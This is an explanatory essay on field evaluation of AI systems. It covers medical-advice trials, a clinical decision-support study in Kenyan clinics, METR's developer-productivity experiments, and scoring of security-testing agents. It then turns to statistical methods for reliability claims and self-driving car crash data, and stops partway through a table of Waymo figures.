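In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, deciding what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group had no AI. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These participants were no better than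 the control group at choosing the right level of care and worse at identifying conditions, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised).

Participants often left out information that the model needed, and had trouble using its suggestions. A written test case avoids the first problem because a clinician has already selected the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and such a case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

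The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or more anxiously. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Benchmark designers have begun to test for this skill. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, is based on the idea that the best response to a vague complaint may be a question and a brief safety warning. It cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

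Medical training does not remove the problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each made 16 decisions about skin conditions. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model's help made physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. If a model's advice corrects ten wrong decisions but causes four new errors, the number of correct decisions still rises by six. Evaluators can find the four new errors only if they record each physician's answers before and after the advice.

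### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red light. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice.

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits with 106 clinicians. They asked 108 physicians to rate the notes from 5,666 visits without telling them which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic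 error in every 18.1 visits. This is a difference of 5.5 percentage points, which implies errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it.

Penda discovered several problems only after clinicians began using the tool with patients. When many clinicians used it at once, its answers arrived too late, until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues for whom it ran in shadow mode. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed each one how they compared with their peers. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it, and a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

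The raters saw only the notes, and a tool that checks notes might improve the notes more than the care. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

In a separate trial of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

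After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had a useful benefit or none. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, probably because the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. Because failures were so rare, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the tool prevented more than a third of them.

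The notes did improve again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. Experts judged 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%.

A 14-day count of treatment failures also misses some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Finding such a defect early may save a life without preventing a treatment failure within two weeks. One case cannot show how often this happens, but a longer trial could.

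### Software developers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools save experienced programmers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the computer equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers estimated

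S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

The developers in the study took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. An employer who relied on a survey of them would have wrongly concluded that AI saved time.

Because the developers listed each task before the coin toss, AI could not change what the researchers were counting. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise when AI writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pieces. But the METR trial had few participants, who reported their own working times. Its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The developers also knew their projects very well and worked to strict quality standards, which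 left AI less to contribute.

The tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

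METR (2026) considers its new data very weak evidence. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. Researchers also struggle to find people willing to work without a tool they depend on. According to Dubach, between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. If these were the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment understated the benefit. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much.

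### What a success rate leaves out

Results from real workplaces can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a manufacturer announces that its robot picked and packed car parts on a working production line with 96% success. The result would be impressive because a factory is a much harder setting than a laboratory table. But a manager could not decide from the percentage alone whether to buy the robot.

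The number of attempts behind the figure matters. Both 24 successes in 25 attempts and 2,400 in 2,500 make 96%, but the smaller sample is compatible with a true rate of about 80%. The manager would also need to know the operating envelope, including which parts the robot handled, how long it ran without a break and whether anyone helped it. They would also need to know whether a part dropped and picked up again counted as a failure.

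How much the remaining 4% matters depends on how fast the robot works and what happens when it fails. A robot that packs one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, that takes 38 minutes per shift. If a failure stops the production line, or a wrong part reaches a finished car, the robot might cost more than it saves. The manager would also want to know how often people make the same mistakes.

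### Security agents on realistic targets

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and AI agents now do some of this work. Many benchmarks for these agents are puzzles that are simple to score because the agent either finds a hidden piece of text, called a flag, or does not. Real systems have no flag, and the company wants a list of weaknesses without knowing how many there are.

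*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring an AI agent on the weaknesses it reports. Experts first list the known weaknesses of a realistic target. A language model then matches the agent's findings to the list, and an algorithm counts each weakness only once, however often the agent reports it. Experts periodically review the unmatched findings, because some are real weaknesses missing from the list.

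A score can therefore change after the test. Suppose an agent reports eight weaknesses, and six of them are on the list of ten known weaknesses. It has found 60% of the known weaknesses, and 75% of its reports count as correct. If an expert confirms that one of the other two is real, the list grows to eleven, and the agent's scores rise to 64% and 88%. Another agent that found six of the original ten but missed the new one falls from 60% to 55%, so testers have to rescore every agent whenever the list changes.

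Conde and colleagues also recommend tracking time and money spent, and pooling the findings of several runs. An agent that finds different weaknesses each time can be more useful than one with a slightly higher average that keeps finding the same ones. Most of the researchers work for the security company Ethiack, so they have a commercial interest in how buyers compare such agents, but they have published their scoring code.

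### Field evaluation against benchmarks

Supporters of field evaluation argue that benchmarks leave out what people do with a system's output. Schwartz and Waters, who both helped write the ARIA plan, point out that staff may have to check or redo a "correct" answer, which turns a supposed saving into extra work. They compare benchmarks to laboratory results in medicine and want AI to have an equivalent of epidemiology, which follows what happens across many places over time. Mark Przybocki of NIST argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody anticipated. Penda's slow responses and late notes are good examples, since no medical exam for GPT-4o would have exposed them.

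Benchmarks have practical advantages over studies like these. A developer can run one on the day a model is finished, while the results of the Penda patient trial appeared about a year after it ended, when OpenAI had released several newer models. METR's original experiment took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 at the rate METR paid, to estimate one number with a wide margin of error. Benchmarks are also easy to repeat, whereas METR could not recreate its control group a year later. Because benchmarks give every system the same tasks, they allow comparisons between systems that the ARIA scores do not. NIST continues to work on benchmarks too, and in 2026 it issued guidance on making their results statistically sound, as ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

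Conde and colleagues reply that benchmarks are often tidy and cheap because their designers have removed what makes real work difficult. Schwartz and Waters's project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), aims to make field evidence cheaper by sharing the cost. Sponsors would pay for trials in a "testing sandbox", where large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely and describe how they adapted or abandoned them. A "metrics hub" would turn these accounts into regularly published indicators. This could make field results easier to compare, but the panellists, like the volunteers who played customers for Zhou and colleagues, would have little personally at stake.

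Much of the disagreement is about whether benchmarks rank systems correctly. If the model with the better score also helps patients more, a hospital can use the benchmark to choose between two products, even if both do worse in practice than their scores suggest. None of the trials above tests this, because each compares people with and without AI rather than one product with another. The hospital also has to decide whether to use AI at all, which it can't do from a ranking alone. A hospital that chose the highest-scoring of the three models in the study by Bean and colleagues would still have had no evidence that it helped people more than using no AI.

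## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Penda's patient trial could not settle whether AI Consult prevented treatment failures, because so few patients had one. Many reliability claims concern much rarer events, such as one wrong refund in 10,000 requests or one death in 100 million miles. A tester can calculate in advance how much use is needed to support such a claim, and it is sometimes more than any developer can manage before release.

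### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r failures per task, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is then

P(no failure) = e^(−rn).

Take a company that claims its chatbot fails at most once in 10,000 tasks (r = 0.0001). A clean run of 10,000 tasks is weak support, because a chatbot that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of producing one. For 95% confidence, the tester needs a run so long that a chatbot at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

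e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

The company therefore needs 30,000 tasks without a failure. The airline claims that its refund agent has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 requests without a failure. That implies nearly the same failure rate, about one in 9,500, so the airline needs about 28,400 requests without a failure. A tester who wants 99.99% confidence needs more, because the factor of 3 becomes 9.2, as *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates.

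A 95% confidence level means that a chatbot worse than claimed would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. Good chatbots often fail the test too. One that errs once in 20,000 tasks, half as often as the company claims, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without an error.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. US road deaths averaged 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so testing for them takes far less driving. To show with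 the same confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, the company would need 3.9 million miles without an injury for the rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a crash for the rate of reported crashes.

### When some failures occur

If the tester sees k failures, the claim can still hold, but it needs a longer test. The tester now looks for the n at which a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of k or fewer failures:

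e^(−rn) × [1 + rn + (rn)²/2! + … + (rn)^k/k!] = 0.05.

| Failures seen | n as a multiple of 1/r | Chatbot, one failure per 10,000 tasks | Car, human-level death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 tasks | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 tasks | 435 million miles |
| 3 | 7.75 | 77,500 tasks | 711 million miles |
| 10 | 16.96 | 170,000 tasks | 1.56 billion miles |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the company plans 30,000 tasks, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,400. A chatbot exactly at the limit can now pass with no failures in the first 30,000 tasks or one in 47,400, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the company keeps extending after each failure, the chance rises further. Planning for a few failures from the start is fairer to a good system. The chatbot that errs once in 20,000 tasks has a 46% chance of passing a test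 that allows three failures in 77,500 tasks.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it takes to measure a death rate instead of only bounding it. Estimating the human-level rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to observe. If a car is truly 20% safer than human drivers, a company would have to test it for 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it is safer, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

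### Bringing in earlier evidence

These calculations ignore everything the tester knew before the test. In Bayesian inference, the tester first describes how likely each possible failure rate is, then updates this prior distribution with the test results. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. After k failures in n tasks, the parameters become α + k and β + n. With α = 1 and β = 20,000, the tester begins 86% confident that the chatbot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. This prior is equivalent to 20,000 tasks without a failure, so the company needs only about 10,000 more.

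Standard Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify a complete prior distribution, but they may have evidence for only one or two points on it. When a test produces few failures or none, the parts they guessed can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only what they can justify, then uses the prior that fits those constraints and gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

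Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose an assessor believes, with probability θ, that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the car either only just meets that goal or is only just worse than a human. The number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human is then

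n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε),

where p is the human death rate per mile, ε is a hundredth of it, and 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With θ at 90%, the company needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ at 10%, it needs 476 million. The formula gives almost the same answer as theirs, 273 million, when θ is 50%. At 95% it gives zero, so a company that could justify that much prior confidence would not have to test on the road at all.

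Much therefore depends on the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the records of similar systems, and formal checks of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and contains no machine learning. Few self-driving cars have a long record, whereas nuclear engineers can draw on decades of experience with comparable equipment. Simulations can miss the failures that matter, and much of the evidence comes from the company that wants to launch the car. Even if engineers can prove that the emergency stop works, it doesn't help if the car's sensors miss a pedestrian and nothing triggers it. A claim of 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement therefore seems hard to defend for a new car. The method is still useful because a regulator can try several values of θ and see whether the decision changes.

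With a strong prior, a single failure can also greatly increase the testing required. The assessor in the example is 90% sure that the car is safe, but "safe" could mean almost perfect. An almost perfect car would practically never kill anyone, so a single death suggests that this car is not safe after all. If the best conceivable rate is one death in 10^15 miles, as Zhao and colleagues assume, their formula raises the requirement after one death from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, which the standard calculation requires only after ten deaths.

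A prior is conservative only in relation to a particular claim, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The worst-case prior for confidence in a death rate differs from the one for the chance of a million miles without a death, so an assessor who reuses one for the other may be too optimistic. Vague records can also make an assessor too optimistic. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that a log that doesn't distinguish between these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

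### Clustered failures and uneven data

The zero-failure bound assumes that failures are independent, but they often come in runs. If the airline changes its baggage policy overnight and the agent still uses the old one, it may give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks that morning. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with a second parameter, λ, the probability that a failure follows directly after another. For rare failures, the chance of a clean test becomes roughly

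P(no failure) ≈ e^(−(1−λ)rn).

The earlier chatbot, which fails once in 10,000 tasks on average, has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure if its failures are independent. If failures come in runs of two on average (λ = 0.5), the chance is 22%, and for runs of ten (λ = 0.9) it is 74%. With runs of ten, the tester would need 300,000 clean tasks for 95% confidence. A clean test provides no evidence about λ, because there are no failures to compare. The tester has to judge whether runs are likely from the way tasks arrive, and make them less likely by spreading the test over many days and customers.

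Clustering also widens the margin of error when failures are common. Suppose the agent fails in 50 of 1,000 test conversations. If all 1,000 are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 3.6% to 6.4%. But if the tester wrote 100 refund cases and phrased each in ten ways, conversations about the same case will tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

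1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per case and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, and the interval widens to 2.4% to 7.6%. The 1,000 conversations are worth only about 270 independent ones. Repeating the same tasks many times is a useful way to study an agent's consistency, but it adds less evidence about the next customer than the total number of runs suggests.

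Field data can also be overdispersed, which means that counts vary more than the model allows. In a Poisson model, the usual choice for counting rare events, the variance equals the mean. To check this, Pan and colleagues took the monthly disengagements of four companies' self-driving cars and calculated

φ = [sum of (observed − expected)²/expected] / (number of months − number of fitted parameters).

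A φ near 1 means the counts vary about as much as the model allows. Waymo's φ was 2.03, so its counts varied about twice that much. The company's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying the error by √φ raised it to 1.6 points, which was enough to remove the weak evidence of improvement. The evidence that disengagements per mile fell by 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI held up after the correction. The correction doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from new routes, different cars or a few bad weeks.

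### Updates and unfamiliar conditions

Developers may release a new version before the test is finished, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence carries over. Suppose the first version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the human-level claim with a 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million more, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the first version did. The assessor's strong prior belief was about the first version, so any doubt about the update makes that belief apply less strongly to the second.

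The same calculation applies when a car moves to another city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raised confidence only from 84% to 90%, and adding more would have raised it by almost nothing.

A test can mislead even if the software never changes, because the mix of tasks may differ from real use. Suppose the refund agent fails on one in 100,000 simple requests and one in 1,000 complicated ones. If 99% of the test requests are simple, it fails about once in 50,000 and has a 55% chance of handling 30,000 test requests without a failure. If only 80% of real requests are simple, it fails about once in 4,800 in real use, twice as often as the company claims. A longer test with the same mix would not fix this.

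### Accelerated testing

Failures tend to concentrate in difficult cases, so testers can save time by running more of those cases. Pan and colleagues distinguish between running a system more often, feeding it faulty or hostile inputs, and putting it in harsh conditions such as bad weather or failing tools. These methods find weaknesses faster, but a larger share of runs will fail in the test than in normal use.

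Importance sampling corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the share of cases of type x in real use and q(x) their share in the test. The tester counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) failures, adds these up and divides by the number of tests:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures.

Suppose 98.9% of the airline's refund requests are ordinary, 1% involve a missed connection between two airlines, and 0.1% concern children travelling alone. The tester runs 10,000 conversations, half of them ordinary and half about missed connections, but none about children. The results are as follows:

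| Type of request | Share in use, p | Share in test, q | Failures | Weight, p/q | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 50% | 1 | 1.978 | 1.98 |
| Missed connection | 1% | 50% | 100 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Child travelling alone | 0.1% | 0% | none tested | undefined | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 1%, but the weighted estimate is about 4 failures per 10,000 requests. A random sample of 10,000 real requests would have included only about 100 missed connections, with perhaps two failures among them. The accelerated test gives a much better estimate for missed connections but a worse one for ordinary requests, because half of the weighted estimate comes from a single failure on an ordinary request.

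If the agent fails in half of all cases involving children, these cases add 5 failures per 10,000 requests, and the true rate is about 9 instead of 4. The estimate and its margin of error both omit these failures, because no weight can correct for a case that the tester never ran. If the tester had run one such case among 10,000, it would have a weight of 10, and its failure would raise the estimate from 4 to about 14 per 10,000. The tester can limit both problems by reserving part of the test for a random sample of real requests, since 10,000 of these would include about ten involving children.

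The tester also has to know p(x). If a storm raises the share of missed connections from 1% to 3%, the estimated failure rate doubles. For rare traffic situations, these shares often come from a model of how other drivers behave, and errors in that model directly affect the estimate. Reweighting can't estimate how often attacks will cause failures, because attackers don't pick their inputs at random.

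### Near misses as a proxy

Another way to shorten a test is to count a related event that happens more often than the one of interest. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed measuring crashes instead of deaths. He read from their graph that this would take about a million miles, or 10,000 miles for each of 100 cars. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will have them too.

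The argument works if crashes of automated cars are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. Human drivers had about 174 reported crashes for each death. An automated car that crashed half as often would still cause 50% more deaths if its crashes were three times as likely to kill. This might happen if it avoided minor bumps in car parks but sometimes failed to brake at high speed. A tester can therefore draw conclusions about deaths from a low crash rate only by also comparing how severe the crashes are.

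Near misses are more frequent still, but their link to deaths is weaker. Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software, were once a popular measure because they often happen when a collision seems likely. But a driver may take over unnecessarily or fail to notice a danger. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn against using disengagements per mile as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so the number of disengagements could fall while the remaining mistakes become more dangerous. A company can also lower its figure by telling drivers to intervene less. Near misses are still useful for finding faults, and they would be a better proxy if testers first used past data to show that near misses predict crashes.

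### Can driving prove that a car is safe?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that a company cannot show that a self-driving car is safe by test driving it. The three were researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They start from a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours. At 30 miles per hour, a company would have to drive 30 million miles to show that its car is as good. They think society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. The company would have to drive that distance again if it changed a single line of the planning software.

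Their figures are too low, and correcting them strengthens the argument. They set the test distance at 1/r miles, where r is the highest acceptable rate of fatal accidents per mile, but a car with exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of completing the distance without a fatal accident. At 95% confidence, their test for human-level safety takes 90 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's test is three times as long because they use a lower human death rate. With that rate, demonstrating a thousandfold improvement requires 275 billion miles.

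A larger fleet could cover the required miles faster. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a commentary published shortly before the RAND report, Kalra (2016) calculated that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks, and described widespread deployment as the true test. That is fast enough to test whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers, and robotaxi companies now make this comparison using crash rates. Testing whether the cars are a thousand times safer would take the same fleet about 125 years. Feasibility therefore depends on how much safer the cars have to be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their thousandfold figure on comparisons with airbags and aircraft, and give no evidence of what the public would accept.

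Kalra's answer also means that the public uses the cars before the evidence is complete. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping for limiting the risk. A company starts with few cars and uses the miles driven so far to calculate a conservative lower bound on the chance of completing the next stage without a failure. As safe miles accumulate, the company can justify larger stages. The first passengers still face more uncertainty than later ones, but starting with few cars exposes fewer people to it.

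A company does not seem to need to restart its testing from zero after every software change. Zhao and colleagues' calculation shows that miles driven before an update can still replace much of the new testing if engineers can argue convincingly that the update does no harm. That argument is much harder to make for a retrained neural network than for a small correction to ordinary code, and with only 80% confidence that the update is harmless, the earlier miles replace little or none of the new testing.

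Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject simulation as a substitute. A simulator that perfectly predicts one driving program's accident rate may be wrong about a new program, because the new program may do something odd that confuses human drivers and the simulator may not include their reaction. A simulated death rate is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it can inform a prior if the assessor allows for the simulator's errors.

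Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose instead to write mathematical rules for safe driving, such that a car that follows them never causes an accident, and to prove that the planning software obeys them. The car must still see other road users correctly, so they also propose at least two independent sensing systems. If each system misses one object in 1,000, both would miss the same object only once in a million, and testers need far less data to check the one-in-1,000 rate. The researchers estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough.

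This saving depends on the systems making unrelated mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks and found that their errors had a correlation of about 0.6, even when the networks had different designs and training data. With that correlation, two systems that each miss one object in 1,000 would both miss the same object about 600 times in a million. Using different sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to achieve the full saving. The experiments used small academic datasets, so the correlation between a real car's camera and radar could be much lower, but a company that relies on independence would have to measure it. Companies look for such a shortcut because checking a camera system directly is so expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving one ten times safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5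 trillion labelled images and cost more than €1 trillion.

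## Self-driving cars on public roads

Self-driving cars have the richest public field record of any AI application, because US companies must report crashes to the federal government and Waymo also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, nearly the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Crash reports can mislead without mileage. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled because its fleet had grown, while its crash rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

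### Disengagements

Before driverless services existed, test cars had too few crashes to compare, so people compared disengagements, which California required companies to report. In their reanalysis of 479 disengagements from 2017 to 2019, Pan and colleagues assumed that each company's rate per mile changed by a constant percentage every month. Their estimates and standard errors, which allow for overdispersion, give these results:

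| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about four-fifths over the two years, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. But Waymo had the lowest rate, and a company that starts with few disengagements has less room to improve. The monthly totals don't show differences between individual cars, and Zoox drove too little to establish a reliable trend.

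Disengagements are a poor measure of danger because they depend on the safety driver's judgement as well as the car's performance. They also stop being useful once a company removes the driver, which is when the public most needs to know how safe the car is.

### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Before that, it learned of such crashes from the media, the police or companies that volunteered the information, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

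The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out two deadlines:

- Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report any crash after which a vehicle needs towing.
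- Companies have until the 15th of the following month to report other crashes of automated vehicles that cause property damage. These count only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the hitting.

The order names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of automated-vehicle crashes a year, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

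The $1,000 threshold dates from a 2025 amendment, which also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amendment did nothing about companies that under-report. NHTSA says the dropped crashes seldom led to follow-up. That is a good reason for an agency looking for defects to drop them, but the change makes trends harder to interpret, because the number of reports can now fall without any change in safety.

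### From crash reports to a fair comparison

Human drivers have no equivalent reporting duty, so researchers comparing them with Waymo have to build a benchmark from police records. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist sets out good practice for these comparisons and is being developed into an international standard. It is not fully independent of Waymo, because its lead author also led the paper behind Waymo's human benchmarks.

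A researcher comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers first chooses a definition of a crash that works for both. Police records leave out most minor collisions, whereas Waymo reports many of them. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault.

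Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also have to use the same unit. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should compare its rate with the 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 crashes.

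The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while the same increase from 750,000 to a million reduces it by only a quarter.

The researcher then compares the cars with human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The benchmark for injury crashes is much higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 per million miles, than in Phoenix, at 1.95. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the one for Phoenix. Waymo can't match the time of day in the same way, because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages.

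The researcher must then allow for human crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the police figure from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the human rate with this correction and 74% lower without it. The 32% is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the human figures for crashes in which an airbag deploys or someone is seriously injured, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

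Finally, the researcher calculates a confidence interval. Waymo uses an exact Poisson method, which suits small counts because it does not assume that the errors are symmetrical.

### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, with 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.22. The table below gives the figures through June 2026. Its last two columns are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

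| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
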